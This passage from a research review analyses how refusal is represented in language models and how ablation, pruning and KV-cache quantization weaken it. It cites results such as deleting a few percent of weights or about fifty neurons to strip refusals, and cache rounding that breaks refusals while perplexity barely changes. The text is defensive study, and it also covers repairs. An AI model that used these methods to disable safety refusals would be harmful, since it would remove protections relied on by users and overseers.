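A model can also recognize a sensitive topic without refusing. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) argues that recognition and response are separate systems joined by a learned link, which varies between developers and models. Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, summarizes the evidence from four models that answered politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Probes identified sensitive questions with 93.8 to 99.0% accuracy in every model, including on categories left out of the probes' training. Yet human reviewers found propaganda in 94% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers, while 88% of GLM-4-9B's answers were accurate and 59% of Phi-4-mini's were evasive.

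Frank looked for the link in three models by swapping the activations of individual heads between sensitive questions and similar harmless ones. In Qwen3-8B, the best candidate was a head in layer 17 that attends to the sensitive word. It contributes less than 1% of the refusal signal at the output and ranks 292nd of 1,152 heads by direct contribution, so a tally of signed contributions would give it almost no weight. But ablating it reduced the contributions of five of the six later heads that Frank tested.

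Later heads jointly produce a refusal. When Frank ablated the corresponding trigger head in Phi-4-mini, the model still refused 32 of 33 harmful requests. When he ablated ten heads in different layers, it refused only eight. As with the features in Gemma-2-2B, several components together seem to control refusal.

Changing the input can weaken a model's recognition of harm as well as the link between recognition and response. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) reports that models responded safely to 100% of harmful requests stated outright, but in only 52 to 60% of cases where they had to infer the harmful aim from incomplete information. With 64,000 tokens of other text added, the safe share was still 95% for explicit requests, but the average for inferred aims fell from 55% to 42%. Non-reasoning models showed a similar gap, so long written thinking cannot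 be the whole cause. These tests measured only responses and do not show whether the models recognized the harm.

Frank rewrote requests in one altered form and measured recognition and the trigger head's influence. The recognition signal fell by 66% in Qwen3-8B, 70% in Gemma-2-2B and 88% in Phi-4-mini. By one measure, the trigger head's influence fell by 70% in Qwen3-8B and about 99% in the other two. In Phi-4-mini, the signal rose above the level for harmless requests only in layers after the trigger head, too late for that head to use it. Because recognition also weakened, the result does not show that the link from recognition to a response generalizes worse than recognition itself. Frank limits his conclusion to the form he tested.

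By an automated count, Phi-4-mini refused none of 120 reworded requests at first, and 58 after its trigger head was given its activation from the original wording. The same change produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, but that model had refused only nine of the 120 requests in their original wording. At least in Phi-4-mini, much of the failure to refuse seems to occur because support for refusal never starts, which can happen without any component opposing refusal.

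## Pruning the neurons and weights behind refusal

Some researchers prune the parts of a model that they have linked to refusal, to learn where in the network refusal is located. Others prune whatever seems least useful, to make the model smaller and cheaper to run. If refusal depends on a few weights, deleting them will destroy it, but it may survive the loss of half the network if the pruning rule happens to spare those weights. Targeted deletion therefore shows how concentrated refusal is, but not how well it survives compression.

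### Deleting weights linked to refusal

Much of this work builds on *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024). They scored every weight in Llama-2-chat for its importance to refusals and, separately, for its importance to ordinary answers. In the 7-billion-parameter version, deleting fewer than 3% of the weights, chosen because they mattered mainly for refusals, raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to over 90%. Average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When they instead deleted the weights with the highest refusal scores, regardless of their importance to ordinary answers, accuracy fell to about 35%.

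Wei and colleagues suggest that refusal is brittle because so few weights are specific to it. Their experiment could not have shown whether some weights oppose refusal, because it scored each weight by an estimate of how much deleting it would change the model's loss on refusals, ignoring the sign of the change. A weight that strongly opposes refusal therefore scores as high as one that strongly supports it. The deleted weights supported refusal on balance, but some may have opposed it.

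They also found that deleting the weights with the lowest refusal scores made the model slightly harder to manipulate, and took this as a sign that those weights undermine safety. But a low score means a weight has little effect on refusals in either direction. A component that strongly suppresses refusals would have scored high, so this improvement is not evidence of one.

### The neurons behind stock refusals

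Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, a different team from the one that added noise to Llama's weights, kept the sign. They searched for the MLP neurons behind refusal and other behaviors in 13 models. Their refusal score is the usual logit difference between refusing and complying, averaged over several opening words. The sign of this score matched the model's actual behavior on 94 to 100% of harmful prompts. They then altered the prompts so that the model would recognize harmful words less easily, and gave every neuron the importance

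I = c · Δa

where Δa is the change in the neuron's activation, and c is how far one unit of activation moves the score, positive toward refusal and negative toward compliance. The product is the change in the neuron's contribution.

Without c, the ranking mixes neurons that support refusal with neurons that oppose it. When Liu and colleagues ranked neurons only by the size of Δa, ablating the top 50 weakened refusal less than ablating the top ten. They explain that some of the other 40 neurons opposed refusal, so ablating them partly cancelled the effect of ablating the rest. Multiplying by c also excludes neurons that react strongly to the prompt but barely affect the score, which may account for some of the improvement.

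A gradient-based ranking gave clearer evidence of opposition. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating the ten highest-ranked neurons raised the refusal score by 31.6%. Those neurons must have opposed refusal on balance, as the suppression heads in reasoning models do. But the experiment did not total the contributions for and against refusal, so there is still no cancellation ratio.

Liu and colleagues use the term "opposition circuit" for a small set of neurons through which alignment training counteracts a tendency from pretraining, such as complying with requests or agreeing with the user. Only two of the eight behaviors they tested in Qwen3-4B fit this description. Ablating 50 neurons chosen for each behavior lowered the refusal score by 64% and the score for rejecting a user's false claim by 80%. Ablation had no effect on the other six, which included mathematics, writing code and choosing a language.

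This opposition is between two stages of training, not between components of the finished model. Of the 50 refusal neurons, 22 have a positive c and 28 have a negative one. But a neuron with a negative c supports refusal if its activation is also negative, and Liu and colleagues describe both groups as favoring refusal. Altering the prompt moved the contribution of each of the 20 highest-ranked neurons away from refusal. The 50 neurons therefore seem to push in the same direction, which makes this a case of concentration.

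Even the claim that alignment training opposes pretraining is doubtful. The base model already favored refusal by about 4 points on the paper's score, and alignment training raised this to about 16, so on that measure it strengthened an existing tendency instead of reversing one. In Qwen2.5-7B, all the detectable weight changes from alignment training were in attention, and none were in the neurons identified as behind refusal.

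### What remains without the stock refusal

Ablating the 50 neurons in Qwen3-4B changed the form of the answer for 80% of 520 harmful prompts, but the model complied with only three, each time with disclaimers. In 57% of cases, it replaced a stock refusal with a warning that the activity was illegal or dangerous. Another 18% of answers were unclear, and some began a story or an article before changing course.

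By ablating more neurons, Liu and colleagues distinguished three regimes:

1. With up to about 50 neurons ablated, the model moves away from stock phrases such as "I can't help with that".
2. Between 50 and 200, it warns about harm without using those phrases. These warnings still appeared after the ablation of 500 neurons.
3. Beyond 200, it uses facts to argue against the harmful premise. None of their ablations removed this behavior.

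They attribute the stock phrases to alignment training, and the warnings and factual arguments to knowledge from pretraining that reaches the output by other routes. If they are right, a model can lose its stock phrases and still refuse to help.

Another of their tests seems to contradict this. On a set of 16 prompts, ablating the same 50 neurons turned 12 of 14 refusals into compliance. That test may have counted every answer without a stock refusal as compliance, which would reconcile the two results. Any measure that detects refusals by their phrasing can overcount compliance in this way. Wei and colleagues also searched for typical refusal phrases, so some of the compliance they counted may have been warnings.

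The experiment also gives a rough estimate of self-repair, which the study of dormant refusal features did not. On a linear version of the score, the 50 neurons' contributions predicted a drop of 38.5 points, and the measured drop was 37.9. Later layers made up for only about 2% of the predicted loss (r = 0.02). Ablating 200 neurons caused a slightly larger drop than predicted. Most of the 50 neurons are in the last fifth of the network, so few later layers could compensate. The warnings seem to survive because other parts of the model produce them, not because suppressing components weaken.

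Resistance to false claims was even more concentrated. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating ten neurons cut the share of false claims the model corrected from 51.5% to zero, while doubling the activity of ten neurons raised it to 88%. But ablating 20 neurons also stopped the model from abandoning its own correct answers when a user challenged them, which it had done 36.7% of the time. The same neurons made the model question both the user's claims and its own, so their effect on truthfulness depended on whether the user or the model was right.

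### Differences between Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Models differ in how much they depend on so few neurons. In the comparison across model families, ablating 50 neurons lowered the refusal score by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in both Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. According to Liu and colleagues, ablation tends to lower the score more in models where the last layer adds more to it, relative to what the residual stream already contains. Llama-3.2-3B is an exception, because its last layer adds slightly more than Qwen3-4B's but its score fell less.

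In Llama-3.2-3B, ablating 50 neurons changed only five of 12 refusals. Ablating 1,000 changed all 12, but about half of the answers were garbled, so it is hard to separate a specific loss of refusal from a general loss of the ability to write.

Neurons in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-9B carry a refusal signal, but attention appears to cancel it before it reaches the output. If so, ablating these neurons does not weaken refusal. The search may also have missed the neurons that matter, because Gemma normalizes the output of each block, which makes the simple formula for c unreliable without a correction.

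### The weights behind harmful answers

Deleting weights can also make a model refuse more. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write a harmful answer after an attack has bypassed its refusal. An abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference, *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Unified Mechanism*, reports the same main findings. For each weight w, the researchers calculated

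score = w · ∂L/∂w

where L is the model's loss on a harmful answer. Unlike Wei and colleagues, they kept the sign. A negative score means that deleting the weight should make the harmful answer less likely. They deleted weights with strongly negative scores, but spared those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

In Llama-3.1-8B and two larger Qwen models, deleting 0.0005 to 0.001% of the weights (roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in the Llama model) sharply reduced harmful answers, even under attacks that normally defeat refusal. Most general abilities changed little. Deleting random weights of similar size did not produce the same drop in harmful answers. When Orgad and colleagues tried to delete factual knowledge in the same way, they could not separate it from other abilities.

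Different types of harm largely share these weights. Deleting weights identified from malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Alignment training seems to make the weights easier to separate from the rest of the model. In early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, deletion reduced harmful answers mainly by making the model refuse. From the DPO stage onward, deletion reduced them even when the model could not refuse.

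The pruned models also became too cautious and refused more harmless questions about finance. Orgad and colleagues infer that some of the deleted weights normally inhibit refusal, which is further evidence of opposition. But when they also disabled refusal, the pruned models often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests. Most of the deleted weights therefore seem to help generate harmful answers, and inhibiting refusal is at most part of what they do.

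Models rely on largely different weights to refuse requests and to write harmful answers, and deleting either set left the other ability mostly intact. A change to the model could therefore damage only one of these abilities, but an efficiency method would do this only if its rule happened to affect one set of weights more than the other.

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) likewise deletes weights linked to unsafe answers. After it removed about 3% of weights in several rounds, only 4.3% of Mistral-Nemo's answers and 3.8% of Mistral-Small's were unsafe. Removing 3% in one uniform pass made a model much less useful. These experiments show that pruning's effect on safety depends on which weights are removed as well as how many.

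### Safety after ordinary pruning

Standard pruning methods don't measure how weights affect refusal. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. Wanda multiplies each weight's size by the typical size of its input and deletes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT estimates which deletions will change a layer's output least and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. All three can delete a fixed share of weights or follow a 2:4 pattern, which keeps two of every four neighboring weights.

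*Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports how unmodified models responded to 300 harmful requests before and after pruning. The table gives the percentage of answers that an AI judge rated harmful.

| Model | Unpruned | Wanda, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% | Wanda, 2:4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 6.0 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.3 | 6.7 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
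| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.7 | 9.3 | 17.3 | 22.0 | 29.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 3.0 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.0 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 43.7 | 43.3 | 54.7 | 53.3 | 70.0 |

Deleting 20% of the weights changed the harmful share by at most 1.7 percentage points across all seven models and all three methods. Yet Wei and colleagues had removed most refusals by deleting fewer than 3% of weights. Ordinary pruning at this level evidently leaves most of what refusal needs intact, and it doesn't upset any delicate balance that refusal might depend on.

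At 50% pruning, the results vary widely between models. Wanda raised the harmful share by 14.3 points in Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.7 points in OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. The 2:4 pattern also deletes half the weights, but it puts tighter limits on which ones, and it damaged safety more in every model.

Pruning often hurt other abilities more than safety. With 50% of its weights pruned by Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B's share of answers that were not harmful fell by about a tenth, from 92.7% to 83.7%. Its math score fell from 69.9 to 31.9 and its coding score from 64.0 to 23.8, both by more than half. All five models of seven to nine billion parameters lost proportionally less on safety than on math or coding. Safety held up worse than general knowledge in Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and better in the other three.

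These figures may understate the loss of refusals, because a badly damaged model cannot write a useful harmful answer. Magnitude pruning at 50% reduced Qwen2.5-7B's math and coding scores to zero. Its share of harmful answers also fell, from 7.7% to 5.7%, but this does not mean the model became better at refusing.

The pruned models also tended to refuse harmless requests more often. With Wanda at 50%, the share refused rose from 0.5% to 2.9% in Llama-3.1-8B, while harmful answers more than doubled. If pruning had mainly weakened the components that support refusal, refusals of harmless requests should not have increased. The models seem to have become worse at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, which can happen without opposing internal components. Some of the extra refusals may also have been responses saying that the model could not do a task because pruning had damaged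 it.

*Pruning for Protection* (2024) found that pruning models by 10 to 30% with Wanda made them resist more jailbreak attempts, but heavier pruning reversed the gain. Llama-2 Chat, which had the most safety training, improved by an average of 8.5%, while Mistral hardly improved. The paper suggests that pruning helps a model generalize to unfamiliar prompts. Pruning could also help by deleting components that suppress refusal, and the reported refusal rates fit both explanations.

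### Refusals lost and gained

A model's overall refusal rate can stay the same while many individual answers change. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied magnitude pruning to six models and tested each on 100 harmful prompts. It reports how many answers changed between refusal and compliance, and how many of these changes were lost refusals. In the remaining changes, the model must have refused only after pruning. With 20% of the weights deleted, the counts were as follows.

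| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 5 |

Together, the models lost 44 refusals and gained 40. At 10% pruning, they lost 28 and gained 35. Li and colleagues conclude that pruning makes safety collapse because refusal depends on small weights. If so, losses should far outnumber gains. They were nearly equal, which suggests that pruning acted like random error on prompts where the models were already close to switching between refusing and complying. A small margin on those prompts is enough to explain this, whether or not opposing components produced the margin.

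However, their method of detecting refusals is crude. It counted any answer containing a word such as "dangerous" or "illegal" as a refusal, so some of the changes may only be differences in wording. They also don't report how many prompts each model refused at first, which is needed to calculate a flip rate.

### Removing whole layers

Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, deleted between an eighth and a quarter of the layers in four models of 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models refused 66 to 97% of unsafe requests before pruning and 29 to 51% afterward. This loss is much larger than in the studies that deleted individual weights, but the models were also smaller.

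Even so, other abilities failed before refusal did. In every model, scores for calling software functions and solving math problems fell to at most 7% of their original values. After a correction for guessing, the safety score, which combines refusing unsafe requests and answering harmless ones, was on average among the two least damaged of six abilities. Deleting a layer removes its supporting, suppressing and backup components together, so the experiment cannot show which of these losses weakened refusal.

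Brief retraining after pruning could change refusal a lot. Before pruning, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of unsafe requests and 51% of harmless ones. Retraining the pruned model on a mixture that included safety examples restored its excessive caution, and it refused 59% of harmless requests. When the mixture had no safety examples, it refused 50% of unsafe requests and only 6% of harmless ones. A shift in the balance toward compliance could explain why both rates fell, but so could a change in the switching point. Dhoka and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both rates.

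### Protecting refusal during pruning

If pruning weakens refusal by deleting the few parts that carry it, protecting those parts should help. Patel, Gervacio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs*, using a method that decides which channels (inputs to a layer's output weights) to skip while the model is running. The method runs a small sample of the input through a few layers. If the resulting activations suggest a harmful request, it keeps the channels that are usually most active on such requests.

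With 30% of channels pruned, this protection raised refusal rates in all three models tested, by 13 to 50% relative to the same pruning method without it. In the model that gained most, the refusal rate was 57% with protection, 38% without it and 32% with random pruning. The paper uses the name Llama-2 for two different sets of gains, so it is unclear which model this was.

The result suggests that refusal depends on channels that ordinary pruning would remove, but not that those channels balance one another. Patel and colleagues chose the channels by activity, which does not distinguish those that support refusal from those that suppress it, so their method may have preserved both.

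Repairs after pruning have had smaller effects. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025) presents a method for restoring safety in pruned models that process images and text. In a Qwen2.5-VL model pruned by 50%, the method lowered the attack success rate by 3.45 percentage points when the model had been pruned with Wanda and by 0.42 points when it had been pruned with SparseGPT.

To protect refusal, *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) gradually deletes the neurons most important for safety and retrains the model after the deletions, so that other neurons have to take over their work. This should make refusal less sensitive to independent errors, but not to a change that weakens all the supporting components together.

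## Quantizing the key-value cache in eleven models

Operators can save memory by pruning weights, or they can leave the weights unchanged and compress the key-value cache, the model's stored record of the conversation. This cache takes up much of the memory in long conversations. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) rounded it to fewer bits in eleven models and counted lost refusals. Some models lost most of their refusals at a precision that barely affected others. Their proposed explanation involves a weak refusal signal and thin margins, but no opposing components.

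### How rounding disturbs attention

Each attention head compares the newest token with all earlier ones. For an earlier token t, the head has a key vector kₜ, which determines how much attention the token receives, and a value vector vₜ, which holds what the head reads from it. If q is the newest token's query vector and d is the length of a key, then

output = Σ wₜvₜ, with wₜ proportional to exp(q·kₜ / √d)

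The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the model stores them instead of recomputing them for every new token.

Rounding adds a small error to each stored number. Errors in the values enter the output directly, and those from different tokens partly average out. An error in a key changes the exponent used to compute a token's attention weight, and adding 0.7 to that exponent doubles the token's weight relative to the others. This is one reason rounding keys can do much more damage. At 4 bits, rounding only the keys of Qwen-2.5-7B broke 475 of 515 refusals, and rounding only the values broke three. The difference was smaller in Mistral-7B, where rounding the keys broke 38 of 328 refusals and rounding the values broke 29.

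Keys also tend to have larger rounding errors, because a few of their channels (the individual dimensions of the vector) have a very wide range. With b bits, a simple quantizer has 2ᵇ evenly spaced levels. If all channels share them, the step between levels is

Δ = R / (2ᵇ − 1)

where R is the range of the widest channel. At 4 bits, a channel with a range of 150 makes the step 10. Another channel with values between −2 and 2 then rounds to zero everywhere, and its information is lost.

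Researchers call the wide channels outlier channels. *Accurate KV Cache Quantization with Outlier Tokens Tracing* (2025) shows them in a Llama 2 model, and *Kitty* (2025) finds large differences between key channels in Qwen3-8B. But *VecInfer* (2025) reports that keys remain more sensitive than values even after a transformation suppresses the outliers.

### Thresholds that differ by model

The eleven models have between 3.8 and 72 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues used 1,894 prompts from five sets:

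- AdvBench, with 520 harmful requests
- HarmBench, with 320 harmful requests
- XSTest, with 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that resemble them
- IFEval, with 541 instructions whose results a program can check
- their own set of 63 harmful, privacy-related and jailbreak prompts

They left the weights at 16 bits and rounded only the cache. A safety classifier, WildGuard, labeled each answer as refusal or compliance and agreed with human raters on 94% of a sample of 200. The table gives flip rates on AdvBench, relative to each model's refusals with a 16-bit cache, and the factor by which perplexity on ordinary text increased.

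| Model | Flip rate, 4 bits | Flip rate, 3 bits | Flip rate, 2 bits | Perplexity, 4 bits | Perplexity, 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 90.3% | 80.6% | 80.2% | ×6,900 | ×10,700 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.2% | 17.1% | 80.2% | ×1.03 | ×1.35 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.6% | 11.4% | 93.1% | ×1.10 | ×2.6 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 5.4% | 20.1% | 83.1% | ×1.03 | ×1.26 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 4.8% | 43.7% | 98.0% | ×1.19 | ×4.9 |
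| DeepSeek-7B | 3.7% | 51.6% | 85.5% | ×1.09 | ×9.1 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 1.8% | 2.4% | 87.2% | ×1.03 | ×2.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% | 1.7% | 58.1% | ×1.12 | ×4.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.2% | 0.8% | 91.8% | ×1.02 | ×1.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.2% | 1.2% | 98.4% | ×1.10 | ×3.6 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.0% | 1.2% | 50.0% | ×1.02 | ×1.20 |

At 8 bits, no model lost more than 3.2% of its refusals on this set. Below 8 bits, the losses often rose suddenly. Removing a single bit raised Gemma-2-9B's loss from 0.8% to 91.8%.

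Qwen-2.5-7B failed earliest. On the directly harmful requests in the team's own set, it lost 5 of 18 refusals at 6 bits and 15 at 5 bits. But its other abilities had also failed by 6 bits, where its perplexity rose from 6.5 to 1,803 and the share of IFEval prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 69.5% to 16.8%. Even at 8 bits, it failed 23% of the IFEval prompts it had previously passed, while losing only 0.2% of its AdvBench refusals, so refusal held up better than instruction-following in this model. *KVTuner* (2025), which is unrelated to refusal, also describes most of the model's layers as sensitive to low-precision keys.

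Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while its perplexity rose by only 3%, which makes it the best example of a loss that ordinary quality checks would miss. However, its overall refusal rate only fell from 63.1% to 61.9%. It lost 50 refusals, so it must have gained about 44 on prompts it had previously answered. Mixtral's losses and gains at 4 bits were also nearly equal, at about 40 each. As with light pruning, these changes look like random error on prompts where the model was already close to switching between refusing and answering.

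At 3 bits, Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to nearly five times its original level, but the model lost only 1.7% of its AdvBench refusals, the reverse of a hidden safety loss. At 2 bits, perplexity rose about tenfold or more in every model, so the worst refusal losses coincided with general breakdown.

### An 8-bit format used in production

Xu and colleagues simulated most of the rounding, so they also ran Qwen-2.5-7B in vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the cache in 8-bit floating-point formats. The model lost 30 of 99 refusals with e5m2 and 7 with e4m3. In the simulation, it had lost only 0.2% with evenly spaced 8-bit levels.

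The two formats store a number's scale in five and four bits, which leaves only two and three bits for its digits, so rounding can change a number by up to about 11% and 6%, respectively. This error grows with the size of the number, so a wide channel does not set the rounding step for a narrow one. Lost information in the narrow channels therefore can't easily explain Qwen's losses here, and large errors in the wide channels are a more likely cause.

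### Why a weak signal drowns first

To explain how refusals can disappear while perplexity stays low, Xu and colleagues compare the signal-to-noise ratio of a whole internal state with that of the part that matters for refusal. Let h be a state with d dimensions, and suppose that rounding adds noise with variance σ² to each dimension. The overall ratio is

SNR = ‖h‖² / (dσ²)

Now suppose that refusal depends only on a subspace S with r dimensions, and let h_S be the part of h that lies in it. The total noise in that subspace is rσ², so

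SNR_S = ‖h_S‖² / (rσ²)

Dividing one by the other gives

SNR_S = α · SNR, where α = (‖h_S‖² / r) / (‖h‖² / d)

The factor α is the subspace's energy (squared length) per dimension, relative to the average. If the overall signal-to-noise ratio is 1,000, the noise is typically about 3% as large as the signal. In a subspace with an α of 0.01, the ratio is 10 and the noise is about 32% as large. With an α of 0.001, noise and signal are equally large. For refusal to be fragile, the signal in its subspace has to be weak per dimension. A small number of dimensions is not enough, because a smaller subspace also contains less noise.

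The algebra is sound under these assumptions, but nobody has shown that refusal has a small α. Xu and colleagues state that refusal is 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable than the full representation, which corresponds to an α between 0.01 and 0.001. They chose this range to fit the gap they saw between perplexity and refusal, and did not measure α in any model.

The researchers rounded the most sensitive layer of two models to 3 bits and projected the error onto a refusal direction. The projection was 7.50 in Qwen-2.5-7B, where the total error was 131.7, and 0.91 in Mistral-7B, where the total error was 29.2. This is their closest measurement to a signal-to-noise ratio, but it covers only the noise and leaves out the strength of the refusal signal. The refusal direction also came from the residual stream, and the paper does not explain how it compares that direction with errors in keys and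 values.

The results for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B also count against a general rule that refusal has the weakest signal. Rounding hurt Llama's prediction of ordinary text long before it hurt the model's refusals, and it hurt Qwen's instruction-following first.

### Thin margins and sudden collapse

The second part of the explanation concerns margins. Let m be a prompt's margin and s the typical size of the noise in its refusal score. If the noise follows a bell curve centered on zero, then

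probability of a flip = Φ(−m / s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A refusal with a margin of twice the noise flips about 2% of the time, and one with a margin equal to the noise flips about 16% of the time. Removing one bit roughly doubles the rounding step, so if many prompts have similar margins, a large share of them can become vulnerable at once. Xu and colleagues suggest that this happens when refusal depends on a single layer, while dependence on many layers spreads the margins out and makes the decline more gradual.

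This fits Mistral-7B at 4 bits, but it can't account for the largest collapses. Noise centered on zero is as likely to strengthen a refusal as to weaken it, so it can't flip more than half of the refusals. Ten of the eleven models lost more than half of theirs at 2 bits. If all of Gemma's prompts had the same margin, a flip rate of 0.8% at 3 bits would imply about 15% at 2 bits, far below the 91.8% observed.

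Something must have either shifted the scores systematically toward compliance or damaged the models so badly that they could no longer refuse. *MixKVQ* (2025) notes that cache errors accumulate across layers and tokens, so treating them as independent noise added once is probably too simple at such low precision.

### The per-channel diagnostic

Whether a separate rounding step for each channel would save refusals depends on which channels carry them. Xu and colleagues test this in four steps:

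1. Round one layer at a time to 3 bits, leaving the others at 16, and find the critical layer, where rounding breaks the most refusals.
2. Count how many layers break more than 10% or 20% of refusals when rounded alone.
3. Round the critical layer again, giving each channel its own step, and compare the flip rates.
4. Choose a repair based on that comparison and the number of sensitive layers.

The comparison in step 3 gives a score called per-channel reduction (PCR):

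PCR = 1 − (flip rate with separate steps / flip rate with a shared step)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, separate steps cut the flip rate at layer 0 from 68.8% to 31.2%, for a PCR of about 55%. In Gemma-2-9B they cut it from 5.4% to zero, for a PCR of 100%.

The link to outliers comes from the size of the rounding error. An error spread evenly over a step of Δ has an average square of Δ²/12, and the step is proportional to the range. Replacing the shared range R with each channel's own range R_c therefore reduces the average squared error in the refusal channels by the fraction

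1 − (average of R_c²) / R²

If the refusal channels are a tenth as wide as the widest channel, this is 99%, but it falls to 19% if they are nine tenths as wide. However, the formula describes rounding errors, and reducing those errors does not necessarily preserve refusals in the same proportion.

The paper distinguishes three ways in which models fail:

- Outliers crush refusal. The channels that carry refusal are narrow, and the shared step is too coarse for them. PCR is high, and finer steps help.
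- Outliers carry refusal. The refusal channels are themselves wide, so separate steps make little difference. The remedy is to keep the critical layers at 16 bits.
- Damage accumulates over many layers. Fixing one layer is not enough, whatever its PCR.

No model clearly showed the second failure. The paper's threshold for it is a PCR below 30%, and the lowest PCR in the study was 50%, in Yi-1.5-9B. Xu and colleagues treat Qwen-2.5-7B as a partial case, but their channel tests suggest otherwise. On AdvBench, rounding only the widest 5% of channels in layer 0 broke 16.1% of refusals, while rounding only the other channels broke 75.1%. Qwen's PCR on that set was also higher, at 74%, which would put it in the first group.

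The number of sensitive layers also depends on the prompts. In Yi-1.5-9B, 33 of 48 layers broke more than 10% of refusals on the team's own set, but none did on AdvBench.

### Repairs without retraining

One repair keeps a few layers of the cache at 16 bits. Another gives each group of 64 channels its own quantization step, so an outlier affects only its own group. The table shows how the prescribed repair changed flip rates on AdvBench.

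| Model | Cache precision | Repair | Flip rate before | Flip rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4 bits | First two layers at 16 bits | 90.3% | 1.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 91.8% | 2.7% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 2 bits | Groups of 64 | 46.2% | 2.5% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 51.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3 bits | First 15 layers at 16 bits | 43.8% | 6.9% |
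| Yi-1.5-9B | 3 bits | Groups of 64 | 19.9% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 10.2% | 4.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 4 bits | Groups of 64 | 15.2% | 7.3% |

The best repairs prevented about 97% of the losses. Grouping added about 3% to the memory of the compressed cache, and protecting two layers of Qwen added 7%. Protecting 15 layers of Phi added 47%, which cancels much of the memory saved by compression. Diagnosing a model took about 35 minutes on one GPU.

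The repairs support the claim that coarse quantization steps caused much of the damage. They also suggest that the damage in Qwen was concentrated, since the first two of its 28 layers accounted for nearly all of the losses. The diagnostic worked on OLMo-2-7B, a model outside the original study, where quantizing in groups of 64 cut the flip rate from 64.3% to 1.8% on the team's own set.

PCR is a less reliable predictor of how much a repair will help. KIVI, an existing method that gives each key channel its own step size, prevented 97% of Gemma's losses at 2 bits but only 22% of DeepSeek's, although DeepSeek had a PCR of 87.5%. A method that spreads outliers across channels before rounding cut Gemma's flip rate at 2 bits from 91.7% to zero but raised Qwen's from 80.2% to 92.4%.

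### Lost discrimination or one side winning

At 2 bits, the models refused between 48% and 99% of XSTest's harmless requests, up from between 2% and 17% at full precision. They also complied with between 31% and 83% of the harmful requests they had previously refused. As with pruning, weaker support for refusal should make models refuse less of everything, and weaker suppression of refusal should make them refuse more of everything, so neither alone explains both results.

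Xu and colleagues interpret this as a loss of the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Phi-3.5-mini at 3 bits fits that description well, because it refused 52% of the harmless requests and between 50% and 58% of the harmful ones. To cause such a loss, rounding only has to obscure the features that identify harm.

At 2 bits, Qwen-2.5-72B refused 95.6% of the harmless XSTest requests but only 1.5% of the harmful ones in AdvBench. A model that could not tell harmful requests from harmless ones should refuse both at similar rates. Its perplexity was almost 10,000, so its answers were probably close to gibberish, and the classifier may have labeled gibberish differently depending on the request. Such labeling can't explain all the 2-bit results, since human raters who counted garbled text as refusal confirmed Gemma's flip rate.

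The choice of judge matters even when the text is fluent. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, discarded 70% of the cache of Qwen2.5-3B instead of rounding it. A search for stock refusal phrases showed refusals falling from 98.0% to 80.5%, while a classifier found almost no change. In 53 of 56 disagreements, a human rater sided with the classifier. Most of these answers still declined to help, but in different words. However, *AnchorKV* (2026) reports that one method of discarding tokens raised the average success rate of jailbreak attacks from 29.9% to 63.2%.

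### What would reveal cancellation

One pattern resembles opposition between layers. Rounding the first seven layers of Mistral-7B to 3 bits broke 34 of 38 refusals, but rounding all 32 layers broke only 23. Mixtral and Qwen-2.5-72B also lost fewer refusals with every layer rounded than with only the first 20 or 40. If later layers contained components that suppress refusal, rounding them could have restored some refusals.

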